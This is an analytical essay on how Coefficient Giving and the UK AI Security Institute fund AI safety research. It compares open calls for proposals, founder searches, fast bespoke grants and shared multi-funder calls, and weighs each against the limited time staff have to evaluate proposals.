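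Headcount is a rough measure of effort. Mendel writes that on large grants he often works with a generalist colleague, who looks into things like the health of an organization's board while he concentrates on the research. If those colleagues belong to other teams, the technical team's headcount doesn't count their work, which may help explain how three investigators could handle $157 million, or more than $50 million each.

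The call and the new staff also depended on each other. Without the call, the three grantmakers would have had to find projects themselves, and Favaloro's earlier search suggests that this would have been slow. If one grantmaker had handled the call alone, applications would have waited in a long queue. The two effects are therefore hard to separate, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

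The call had helped with the shortage of ready projects that Favaloro saw in 2024, but the shortage of grantmakers remained. In late 2025, after the team had hired more people, Mendel still described it as often short of grantmaker time, with only three people investigating grants. According to the job advert, extra staff might make it possible to reopen the call. The supply of applications had apparently outgrown the team's ability to judge them.

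Mendel also thinks the new grants were about as good per dollar as the old ones. That would be impressive, because a funder that triples its giving would normally expect to end up funding weaker projects. But he was writing to recruit colleagues, and he could only judge how promising the projects looked. A typical project grant was for six months to two years, so few of the projects funded that year can have been finished when he wrote.

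### Who chooses the topics

Open Philanthropy told applicants that its list of 21 areas leaned toward subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant to be an objective selection of the most important research. Three areas were marked with daggers, partly because of how staff judged the research. They thought that two of the areas, new transparent architectures and conceptual work on AI risk, had attracted more interest than their chances of progress justified, and that the third, "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, had failed to make clear progress. Open Philanthropy also warned that in all three areas "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals".

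An applicant with a strong moonshot can't tell which of these reasons is keeping the bar high. If it is the first, better evidence of progress might help. If it is the second, even the best proposal may be rejected, because nobody on the team would recognize how good it is.

Some researchers think this leaves out the most important work. In December 2024, shortly before the call opened, John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* compared most of the field to a person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight. Wentworth argued that researchers choose problems that are easy to work on over those that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He was not writing about the call, but the same criticism could apply to a list built around what evaluators already know.

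A commenter on Mendel's post made a similar criticism of the funder itself. After publishing a critical post about AI safety grantmakers, the commenter had three calls with Coefficient Giving staff. The commenter came away with the impression that the organization could fund work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because few of its grantmakers understood those problems in enough technical depth. The commenter made a partial exception for Mendel.

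The commenter's explanation doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Most people who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, so grantmakers have good reason to discount what they hear about which problems matter. The researchers who worry most about the hard problems are also often bad at describing the mainstream experimental view in terms its supporters would accept, which makes them easy to dismiss. A published call does little about either difficulty. An applicant with 300 words has to pitch a project and has no space to argue that the funder's whole list is wrong.

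The list partly supports the critics. Most of the 21 areas are about testing, monitoring or understanding AI systems. Few are about how to train a system that reliably does what its developers intend, though the starred area on alternatives to adversarial training comes close. At least one researcher who otherwise welcomed the call made this objection when it appeared, but accepted that such work often needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing power. Most universities lack these resources, which AI companies have, so it may have been right to emphasize other areas in a call aimed largely at academics.

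One of Open Philanthropy's two stated motivations was to find methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. It thought this would probably take fundamental research as well as engineering. Both areas under "trust from first principles" serve that aim. For moonshots, it offered planning grants of three or six months, which pay someone to develop an idea, consult advisers and find partners before applying for more money. This is a sensible way to deal with a lack of expertise, because the funder risks a small sum and gets a much fuller proposal, although someone still has to evaluate it.

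Mendel accepts part of the criticism, since he counts missing expertise among the reasons the team neglects some subjects. Nadeau commented that he knew much less than Mendel about interpretability and theory, and that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in both. He thought Mendel's contributions to those sections of the call drew better proposals than his own would have. Mendel could also evaluate proposals faster, suggest improvements Nadeau would have missed, and defend unusual grants more confidently to colleagues. Nadeau expected further hires to open up other neglected areas in the same way.

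Despite the tone of their exchange, the critic and the grantmakers both think the portfolio depends on what the people evaluating proposals know. A call can bring in proposals from strangers on any subject, but the funder still needs the knowledge to evaluate them. A call may even make gaps in that knowledge harder to close. When a funder discourages applications in an area it doesn't understand, it sees fewer of them, learns less about the area, and has less reason to hire someone who knows it.

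Hiring is one solution, and the critic thought that a single grantmaker with the right background might roughly double the amount of money that is really well directed. The critic had sent Coefficient Giving about ten names. Many of these people did not want to leave research but would consider regranting, in which a funder gives an outside expert a budget to distribute. In the letter, Berger is lukewarm about regranting as a way to save labor, since moving grantmakers from the funder's payroll to a grantee's doesn't necessarily make them more efficient. That may be true, but it doesn't address the critic's point that the team lacks a kind of judgment that some working researchers have and would offer part-time.

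## Two calls that Coefficient Giving closed in early 2026

Coefficient Giving's technical team has said that, with more staff, it might keep a call open permanently. The funder's AI governance team had already tried this with a call it opened in 2024 with no end date. It closed the call on January 25, 2026, after receiving more applications than it could judge. Two weeks later, the forecasting team stopped taking proposals for its own call. Coefficient Giving changed its plans after people had applied, and before the end of February it had started winding down the fund behind the call.

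### A call with no end date

AI governance is work on the laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Open Philanthropy wanted proposals that could reduce catastrophic risks in six areas:

- technical governance, such as better tests of AI models or better security for them
- government policy, in enough detail for policymakers to debate and carry out
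- policies that leading AI companies could adopt or that governments could require of them
- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, such as forecasts of how quickly AI will advance

Staff suggested spending no more than an hour on the EOI. They judged it mainly on the applicant's record and strategic judgment, and on whether the project had a plausible way of reducing risk. They aimed to answer most applicants within a week and everyone within three. Applicants whose EOI succeeded then spent two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether a grantmaker would investigate it. If so, the usual investigation began.

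Several of the rules saved staff time. A typical first grant was $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and staff directed applicants seeking smaller grants to other funders first. They usually gave no feedback on EOIs. When weighing a project's cost-effectiveness, they counted the time evaluators would have to spend on it. Applicants could also let staff share their proposal with more than 20 other philanthropists, so one review might help several donors.

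In October 2024 Open Philanthropy told applicants that the number of applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the call open but raised its bar for both expressions of interest and full proposals, and warned that it would now reject some that it would previously have pursued. An applicant invited before the change could therefore spend six hours on a full proposal and then be rejected under the new standard.

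A higher bar reduces the number of investigations but barely reduces the screening work, since staff still reviewed every submission. An open-ended call also requires staff to keep screening for as long as it is open. With a deadline, a team can do most of its screening in one stretch and then turn to other work.

The call stayed open for another 15 months. When it closed, Coefficient Giving said it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It still expected its governance giving to grow in 2026, so a lack of money doesn't explain the decision. Applicants seem to have had some notice, because an effective altruism opportunities board listed a January 25 deadline for the call that Open Philanthropy had started.

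### Choosing the grants that take longer

Muehlhauser, whose team ran the governance work, wrote in his May 2026 hiring post that the team had to close its call to shift toward grants it originated itself. These grants take far more staff time per dollar than inbound proposals or renewals. The team made the shift partly because he had come to expect advanced AI sooner, and partly because many critical gaps remained for which it had not received good applications. He added that he would have preferred to have enough staff to do both.

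The funder therefore gave up a route that took less staff time per dollar granted for one it judged more valuable. That choice can make sense when staff time is scarcer than money, though it would be strange for a funder trying to give away as much as possible. Money that a funder doesn't spend today can still pay for something at the funding bar later, so a grant's benefit is the good it does beyond what the same money would do at the bar. A short-staffed funder should want as much of that benefit as possible from each hour of work.

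This can favor the slower route. Suppose, using invented numbers, that $1 million in grants from a call takes 50 staff hours and does 20% more good than the same sum in grants at the bar. The gain is worth $200,000, or $4,000 per hour. Suppose that a new organization also costs $1 million but takes 200 staff hours and does twice as much good as the same sum at the bar. Its gain is worth $1 million, or $5,000 per hour.

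The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the grants from the call exceed the bar by 30%, they gain $6,000 per hour, which is more than the new organization gains. Hours spent on searches that never find a founder also reduce the new organization's gain per hour. However, some applicants to a call would have found money elsewhere, so funding them adds less than it appears to.

Muehlhauser gives no hours or estimates of value that could replace the invented numbers. His comparison also covers all inbound proposals, including those sent by email or through a colleague. A public call probably attracts more weak applications than those routes do, so it may take more staff time per dollar granted than the average inbound grant. Closing the governance call evidently freed enough time to matter, so running it took a good deal of work.

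The call may have failed to fill the gaps partly because of its rules. Staff preferred applicants with a strong record, wanted researchers to work with established institutions, and discouraged new organizations with broad aims. They would consider a new organization with a narrow purpose, but someone hoping to build a large one would have had little reason to apply.

Yet the call described some of what Muehlhauser later wanted. Its examples included a website to track AI companies' safety commitments, and it listed outside audits of those companies as a subject. In May 2026, Muehlhauser was still looking for people to start a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized auditing firms, so describing such projects in public had apparently not produced enough good ones.

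Mendel had a more encouraging experience on the technical team, and he thinks that calls help create good projects. The teams' experiences may have differed because they needed different things. A professor with a laboratory can take up a suggested research topic fairly easily, but a new auditing firm needs a founder who will leave a job and hire staff. Few people would do that after reading an example on a funder's website, so a grantmaker may have to persuade them.

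Some readers doubted that such persuasion works. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the number of grantmakers to hire depended mainly on whether funders can successfully create new projects, and had seen no evidence to justify much confidence that they can. Buhl, who had asked about lowering the standard of rigor, had done some incubator work and thought founding one organization was usually better than getting other people to found two. Buhl argued that a vision is hard to pass on and that the most capable founders are often already doing something equally good.

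Muehlhauser reports "strong success" so far, much of it with founders from outside his team's networks, but he doesn't name the projects or describe their results. We can therefore infer from the closure what the funder believed about the two routes, but we need other evidence to judge whether the funder was right.

### Good proposals and too few people to judge them

Hazell recalled that during his two and a half years on the governance team, plausibly good proposals were regularly rejected or delayed for lack of staff. The funder also kept having ideas for new projects that never got serious attention. He estimated that he spent about a third of his time on work other than grants, such as advising grantees and writing strategy memos, so the team had fewer hours for proposals than its headcount suggests.

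He was encouraging people to become grantmakers when he wrote this, and he didn't say how many proposals were lost. But Open Philanthropy had made much the same admission in October 2024, when it told applicants that it would now turn some of them down for lack of capacity. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem to them.

A short form makes it easier to apply but doesn't increase the number of people who can investigate proposals. Imagine a team that can investigate 50 proposals a year and receives 100 that deserve it. The extra 50 may change which projects get money, but not how many do. They are still useful if the team can pick out the best half with a quick reading. Hazell described the lost proposals as "plausibly" good enough, which suggests that a quick reading often couldn't show whether they were.

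An investigator who likes a proposal still has to make the case for it to the senior staff who approve grants, because a grant that looks obviously good to a specialist may not look that way to them, Hazell writes. An unusually successful call can therefore overload those senior staff as well as the people who read applications.

Giving no feedback also hurts applicants, because a researcher who can't tell whether staff rejected a proposal on its merits or for lack of time may abandon a good project. Other donors could have funded some of these proposals, since many applicants probably agreed to let staff share them. Neither Hazell nor the funder reports how often other donors did so.

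### Applying to a fund that then closed

The forecasting call covered AI that estimates the probability of events, especially those for which past data give little guidance, such as nuclear war. It also covered "sound reasoning", which included tests of whether AI models are truthful and consistent, and tools such as automatic fact-checkers.

While the call was open, Coefficient Giving told applicants that it planned to give about $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It would take proposals until at least January 30, 2026, and expected its forecasting team to spend most of its grantmaking time on them until then. In the first stage, applicants described their project in up to 300 words. Staff suggested spending at most four hours on the form, compared with one hour for the governance EOI, and aimed to reply in six to eight weeks.

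On February 7 Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals, and on February 25 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It had contacted all the applicants and would continue to evaluate their proposals, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had originally announced. It did not explain the decision in the announcement. The fund became inactive on March 30, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund.

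The timing was hardest on people who applied late. Someone who applied on February 6, the last day, could expect a first reply between March 20 and April 3, by which time the fund might no longer exist. Staff had encouraged people to apply before December 1 to join the first round of reviews, and those who did could expect a reply by late January. Coefficient Giving could have spared later applicants some wasted work by pausing the call while it decided whether to close the fund, although we don't know when it began considering this.

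A published call seems to commit a funder to less than applicants might assume. Coefficient Giving had said what it "planned" and "expected" to give, but had not promised it. It had also not published a target number of grants. Its budget and typical grant sizes were consistent with anything from 8 projects to 100, so outsiders can't work out how far it fell short. In practice, the call obliged it to read and answer the proposals, which it committed to doing even after deciding to close the fund.

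The funder thus kept most of its flexibility, but much of the burden fell on applicants. If 200 people had each spent four hours on the form, they would have put 800 hours into a competition that had shrunk by the time staff decided. Coefficient Giving also lost time. Two staff members wrote most of the call with substantial help from a third person, and consulted at least 13 others. The team had then expected to spend most of its grantmaking time on the call for months. Because the call led to fewer grants, each one took more staff time on average.

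A funder can also lose interest in a subject while arranging a bespoke grant, but this disappoints only the few people it has been talking to, and a grantmaker who knows them can warn them early. Existing grantees sometimes get a final year of funding, as in farm animal welfare. People who have only applied to a call have no such relationship with the funder.

Even the successful applicants may have trouble getting more funding, because the fund that chose them can't renew their grants. Coefficient Giving had welcomed specialists in fields such as weather forecasting and supply chains, and told them they didn't need to connect their work to catastrophic risks. If they seek a renewal from the AI fund, they will probably have to make that connection.

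### The calls that opened later in 2026

Coefficient Giving continued to use calls, and its biosecurity team opened one that spring, with an EOI of up to 500 words due by May 11. Coefficient Giving expected the team to direct more than $100 million in 2026 through the call and other routes combined. The team wanted to spend more, and faster, because it thought the risks were growing. It had also noticed that people with exciting proposals were often slow to ask for money.

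Muehlhauser's team felt a similar urgency but drew the opposite conclusion. The biosecurity team may have needed applications more than it needed people to judge them, and if so, a call was sensible. The governance team already had a queue of plausible proposals, so more applications would mostly have made the queue longer.

Other teams ran calls outside AI safety. In June, Mousa's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) announced a call for work on how advanced AI could affect people's health and incomes. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice for its researchers, lists a budget of $10–30 million and an application deadline of August 21.

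In September, Coefficient Giving invited people to propose new global health funds that would make their own grants. It was more specific this time about how much it would support, expecting to make at least ten smaller grants and at least three of $10 million or more. It was also more open about its limits, warning that it might put a proposal on hold even if it was interested. Applicants to the governance call had learned about the staff shortage only after that call began.

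By then Coefficient Giving was also using a public call to look for founders. *Project Tailwind* invites people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that nobody has taken responsibility for. This may save staff some headhunting time, but they still have to decide whom to trust with a new organization and help it get started.

The governance call was still closed in mid-July 2026, and there is no sign that it has reopened since. Coefficient Giving thinks it will probably run more governance calls but has not said when. The Astralis Foundation covered part of the gap that autumn with a call on middle powers, open to researchers in international AI governance until October 23. Hazell had moved to Astralis and drafted the call there with Oscar Delaney.

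## Grants that the funder originates or arranges itself

Muehlhauser's team closed its governance call for proposals to spend more time creating projects that nobody was applying to run. Funders call this active grantmaking, and it is slow. Other grants that funders arrange themselves have become very fast, and Coefficient Giving used them for some of its largest AI safety commitments of 2026. A call for proposals may therefore seem more efficient than searching for a founder but more cumbersome than talking to a researcher the funder already trusts.

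### From a gap to a founder

Staff begin by looking for important work that no organization is doing. In late 2025, the governance team's list of gaps included better tracking of AI incidents, policy advice in important countries that AI groups had neglected, and software that would let companies develop advanced models entirely inside secure computing environments. Staff then outline a project that could fill a gap and look for someone to lead it.

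That search is hard to schedule because a person who could build such software probably has a good job and isn't looking for a grant. Staff have to find the person and try to persuade them, and they may say no. The team advertised for recruiters whose main task would be finding founders, and offered $5,000 for referring someone it hired. Muehlhauser considers the supply of founders a separate limit, but argues that grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer.

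If a candidate is interested, staff reshape the project around that person's strengths and views before funding it. They may then help with early hires, introductions and strategy. Coefficient Giving does similar work with groups it already supports. According to cb, one of its grantmakers worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing security problems, which Heron's new programs address.

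Other people can take on some of this work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists scoping new organizations among the tasks for its fellows. Kairos, a nonprofit that brings talented people into AI safety, has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and will use part of it to incubate new organizations. This saves the funder time, but Kairos's staff will have to do much of the searching and advising instead.

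### Four grants that began with a conversation

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution's founders want strong reasons to believe it will be safe. They plan to pursue many lines of theory and experiment at once and to automate much of the research. Resolution argued in its launch post that separate small groups would share ideas too slowly, and that one large organization could more easily afford the necessary security and computing power.

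According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant is worth up to $160 million, of which $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (July 10, 2026) reports that the grant was announced that week and that Resolution was founded in June, so the two sides must have been talking by the end of May, before the founding.

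A fixed call would have been poorly suited to a request this big. The grant is four times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its entire 2025 technical call, where most awards would be no more than $5 million. The conditional part of the grant also required negotiation. And Resolution's portfolio of theoretical bets on superintelligence looks much like the "moonshots" that the call had discouraged. In a private conversation, the funder could agree to back such a bet without first changing its public list.

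Resolution doesn't seem to be a funder-originated grant, though. The launch post presents the organization as the founders' own idea, and they were already hoping to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving may have influenced the plan in those early conversations, but neither side has described how.

Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's new institute only 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in July 2026. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers.

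Tsimerman got his $10 million in less than the two weeks that an applicant to the 2025 call could have waited for a first reply. According to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute's first full research semester begins in January 2027. Professors usually have to arrange leave well in advance, so the institute could have missed that semester if it had waited four months for a decision. But a Fields Medal is better evidence of mathematical talent than of the ability to run an institute, and it is too early to know whether the visitors will produce useful safety research.

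Redwood Research, a technical lab known for early work on safeguards against sabotage by AI systems, was a much more familiar prospect. Mendel and his colleague Matt MacDermott recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Coefficient Giving presents this as an example of its grantmakers encouraging a grantee to propose bigger plans. It also gave Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, a three-year renewal of $68 million, more than double its support over the previous four years.

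An established group reading a call for proposals cannot know that the funder would welcome a request for 14 times the usual maximum. It would also have to present its expansion as a project on one of the listed topics. A grantmaker who knows the group can ask what it would do with far more money and judge the answer against years of the group's earlier work. Such a grant should therefore require little staff time per dollar.

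In the last example, Jason Gross asked Mendel around the end of 2024 for $10,000 to pay for computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him over several conversations to think bigger. After further discussion, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. They founded Theorem, a company that got into the startup program Y Combinator and then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group. Both founders say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

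A request for $10,000 fell below the usual range of the 2025 call. Even if staff had considered it, the natural response to a small, clear request is to fund or reject it, especially with hundreds of other applications waiting. Staff could have told Gross to revise and resubmit, but someone would still have needed to recognize that a request for computing power could lead to a company, and then find time for several conversations about it.

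When Rishub Jain, a former Google DeepMind researcher, asked for a small grant to cover research expenses, Mendel similarly encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. Jain's new nonprofit, Sampura Research, has since raised $6.5 million from funders including Coefficient Giving.

Schemes with fixed limits can still suit the same people when the work is well defined. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a page from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists 15 awards of up to £500,000 each, including one for a project by Gross, who is now at Theorem.

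Theorem is the best public evidence that a grantmaker's advice can change a project, but it is one anecdote from a post meant to recruit grantmakers. Mendel didn't say how often he had encouraged someone to think bigger without result. Theorem's valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, and we don't yet know how much its software will do for AI safety.

The grants to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman total at least $308 million if Resolution receives the conditional part, nearly eight times the planned budget of the 2025 call. Calls that mostly lead to grants under $5 million can't be as efficient per dollar granted, however well staff run them. Their value has to come from finding people the funder would not otherwise have met.

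### Faster approval without a call

Berger argued in March 2026 for giving staff lower in the organization more authority, and for shorter investigations and approvals for lower-risk grants. George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate then led the spring project to speed up grantmaking. Investigations became shorter, and under the rule of one extra sign-off, the people who knew most about each grant made more of the decisions. Staff also dropped steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the funding bar.

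Resolution's six weeks is much shorter than the four to six months that Coefficient Giving's published guide gives for complex commitments. However, the funder chose to publicize its fastest cases and has not published average times or staff hours from before and after the change. Several people working intensely for twelve days could spend as many hours as one person investigating at a leisurely pace.

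The same changes also make proposals that arrive through a call quicker to handle, but they don't reduce screening time. Suppose a call brings in 500 applications, which take 125 hours to screen, and leads to 40 grants that each take 30 hours to investigate. Screening takes about 9% of the total 1,325 hours. If each investigation takes 15 hours instead, the total drops to 725 hours and screening's share rises to 17%. As investigations get shorter, a funder gains more from a first stage that discourages weak applications.

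Fewer approvals also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's post, one commenter said that Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and suggested this was a reason for care. But a second or third approver might not have stopped that grant, since senior staff may know less about a proposal than the person who investigated it. Extra approvals are most useful when the approvers know something the investigator doesn't.

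### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, its search for founders, in September 2026. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation and medicine, which have institutions such as accident investigators and drug trial regulators to catch dangerous failures. The funder wants entrepreneurs to build similar institutions for AI, and thinks many suitable people now work at the leading AI companies.

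Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of funding:

| Stage | Amount | Period | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Develop an idea, test it and build a team |
| Seed | $2–20 million | 18–36 months | Launch and expand an organization |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not specified | Start with an exceptional team, or expand a proven organization |

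Anyone can fill in Coefficient Giving's public form. Staff invite promising candidates to submit a proposal covering their record, abilities and plans, then hold a short pitch meeting with the strongest. Some candidates can go straight to the meeting. Coefficient Giving aims to decide and pay soon afterwards.

Tailwind is an open call, in that it publishes what it wants, explains the procedure and takes applications from strangers. But Coefficient Giving is also paying for successful referrals, setting up a program of talent scouts, contacting people directly and holding pitch days with other groups. It says in *We want the world's top talent at the helm* that it expects many of its most promising leads to come from these other routes. The open call is therefore partly a way to find good founders whom the scouts miss.

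The form's rules also protect staff time more strictly than the governance call's did. That call aimed to answer every EOI within three weeks, but Tailwind doesn't promise everyone a reply. Software removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated, and the funder may close the form if too many arrive. This should prevent another backlog like the one that overwhelmed the governance team. But an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether a person read the idea or the software wrongly removed it as AI-generated.

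Tailwind is more flexible than most calls once a founder gets through. Applicants can propose ideas that aren't on the funder's list, and those who make quick progress can ask for a larger grant within three months. Coefficient Giving also urges them to talk to people already working on the problem before they start. If a founder finds that the work belongs in an existing organization, the funder will consider paying for a new team there. A grantmaker helping to originate a project would probably give the same advice, but through Tailwind the funder gives it to every applicant at once.

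The results will be a useful test of whether public calls can find founders, but there are no published figures on applications or grants yet. A count of successful founders wouldn't be enough to tell. Coefficient Giving would have to report separately on founders who came through the form and those its scouts or staff had already approached.

### Why known organizations still have funding gaps

Scott Alexander doubted the assumption behind all this recruiting, that funders lack good places to put their money. His list of five organizations with room for another $10 million included MATS and METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models.

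Alexander compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another funder of AI safety work. SFF temporarily hires people who know the field, sometimes including him, to evaluate grants. They investigate for a month or two and move millions of dollars, largely on the commonsense judgment that an organization seems good and needs money. He argued that if this is easy and works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard to do well in that time, SFF may be causing harm and should stop. He couldn't see how SFF could be doing good while Coefficient Giving was desperate for grantmakers and these groups still needed money.

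Muehlhauser pointed to the funding bar and to requests that nobody has had time to review, since staff can't recheck every grantee every few months. He also said that some good organizations want a wider range of donors, and that money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving is harder to find. He added that some funding gaps may already have closed without people knowing, because news of a large new grant can take time to spread.

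The funding bar and the wish for other donors are fairly good answers to Alexander. If METR wants to depend less on one funder, for example, a grant from SFF helps in a way that a larger grant from Coefficient Giving can't. But by citing a lack of time to review requests, Muehlhauser largely concedes Alexander's point. If a well-known group is waiting only because nobody has looked at its latest budget, a temporary evaluator who knows the field could probably help. Muehlhauser didn't say how many gaps each reason explained, and declined to discuss particular organizations. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as Alexander would like.

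Muehlhauser was also unsure about SFF's choices. He didn't know many of the recipients in its latest round, and had information that made him doubtful in some cases. He wondered whether evaluators with more time and background would have made the same grants, which is a fair question about any quick process, including a call that relies on outside reviewers. But neither he nor Alexander offered evidence of how SFF's grants had turned out.

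One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which of these reasons applied to each applicant. That would take little work compared with a new investigation. SFF could then concentrate on groups that need other donors or are stuck in the queue, and look more closely at those whose plans Coefficient Giving had judged too weak.

Even if Alexander was right about all five groups, they would have absorbed only $50 million, or about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. The funder would need many more such organizations, or much larger gaps, to spend the rest that way. Muehlhauser said that his team would probably spend most of its new staff time on strategy and creating projects. As far as he knows, SFF does almost none of this. So temporary evaluators could relieve part of the shortage he describes, but they would be less suited to finding a founder and helping a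 new group through its first year.

### Whether originated grants are worth the effort

The commenter who asked for evidence that active grantmaking works thought AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants. If so, more reviewers would achieve little. New grantmakers would have to create good projects, which the commenter expected to be very hard, as most attempts to build up a field are. It might be better to put more into ordinary fieldbuilding, such as training programs, and let the people who come out of it start their own organizations.

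Someone replied with a list of possible successes, including scientific organizations started by the nonprofit Convergent Research, but gave no results for any of them. They also thought that experience in business might count against the approach, and said they were confused about the whole question.

Berger is more confident. He writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants went to projects for which staff first had to recruit a founder or more or less incubate the organization, and that these projects were far above the funding bar once they existed. His example from outside AI is the Center for Global Development, a research institute that the donor Ed Scott helped start. A funder can clearly help create something valuable, but we can learn little about the odds from these cases, because a list of successes leaves out the searches that never found a founder and the organizations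 that closed.

His own history of MATS suggests otherwise. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to the program that became MATS, then a side project of some students connected to a Stanford group. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. The funder had to recognize a promising proposal from people with little track record, as reviewers for a good open call must also do. It didn't have to think of the idea or search for a founder.

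Berger worries that a more ambitious funder could lose this habit and start treating grantees almost as subcontractors, which he calls the "strategic funder" trap. He sees an advantage in the older approach of funding any proposal that clears the bar, whether or not it fits the funder's strategy. This makes it easier to stay open to grantees, who often know their subject and circumstances better than the funder does.

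The danger seems greatest when a funder originates a grant. The funder has chosen the problem and the founder, and may be the only source of money, so a founder who comes to think the plan is wrong has a lot to lose by saying so. It helps to reshape the project around the founder's own views and to find other donors. Resolution currently depends entirely on Coefficient Giving for funding, but it hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. Its research directors will also have substantial freedom to choose their work.

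An originated grant almost guarantees a close fit with what the funder wants at the start. Whether that is good depends on how well the funder understands the problem. Berger doesn't think one balance between ambition and openness will suit every team, and expects some to focus on starting organizations while others mostly support existing grantees and respond to proposals.

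## Calls shared by several funders, including the UK's Alignment Project

Coefficient Giving has responded to its shortage of grantmakers by hiring, shortening its approvals and closing a call it couldn't staff. A funder can also have someone else evaluate applications. In a shared call, several funders finance grants on one set of topics through one application form, and one team usually does most of the reviewing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such a call, the Alignment Project. Sixteen organizations, including AISI, were backing the project by the time its first 60 grants were announced.

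### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers at launch included Canada's AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the AI company Anthropic. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Private funders could also invest in companies working on alignment.

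The first round attracted more good proposals than the project could fund. On November 27, Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist, posted a call for donors. He wrote that he and the alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications and thought about 100 were very promising, but were £13–17 million short of what they needed to fund them. In February 2026 AISI announced six new backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute. They helped raise the total by £12 million to £27 million (about $36 million), close to what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on its 2025 technical call.

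For a few months, AISI had screened proposals but lacked money. Coefficient Giving had the opposite problem, with money but too few people to judge proposals. A shared call can combine one funder's money with another's screening. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, which paid for more of the projects AISI had already vetted. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the gift created no new selection process and had no influence on the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, another new backer, helped administer it. OpenAI had to decide whether it trusted AISI's judgment, but its staff didn't have to read 800 applications, as they might have for one of the programs that AI developers run themselves.

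It is unclear how much of the £27 million went to the first 60 projects. In February the government described the money as "available" for alignment research. *The Alignment Project*, a later web page from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists more than £27 million as awarded to more than 60 projects in the first round, which would make the average grant about £450,000. Irving's figures suggest a lower average. If his shortfall came on top of the original £15 million, the 100 or so promising projects would have cost £28–32 million, or roughly £300,000 each, and 60 of them about £18 million. AISI may have chosen the more expensive projects, or its total may include computing credits and investments in companies. Until AISI publishes the size of each grant, it is safer to treat £27 million as the programme's total.

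### From 800 applications to 60 grants

AISI received its 800 or more applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It therefore shortlisted about 13% of applications and funded 7.5%, or 59% of the shortlist. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published comparable figures for its 2025 call. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Most of the applications may have come from those eight countries too, but AISI hasn't given a breakdown by country.

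The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 1,200 words on the first form: 500 on the research problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. That is four times the length of Open Philanthropy's 300-word EOI. Applicants also listed up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. If one person can read 500 of Open Philanthropy's EOIs in ten hours, reading 800 full-length AISI forms once would take about 64 hours, before any discussion or checking. AISI had planned to send out the results a week after the September 10 deadline, but this was its first round and it had no earlier numbers to plan from.

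The AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether applicants were eligible, then passed their expressions of interest to its "Research Sponsors", experts who would later help the shortlisted teams. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists five criteria that a proposal had to meet: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's capacity to deliver. The roughly 700 applicants who were not shortlisted got no individual feedback.

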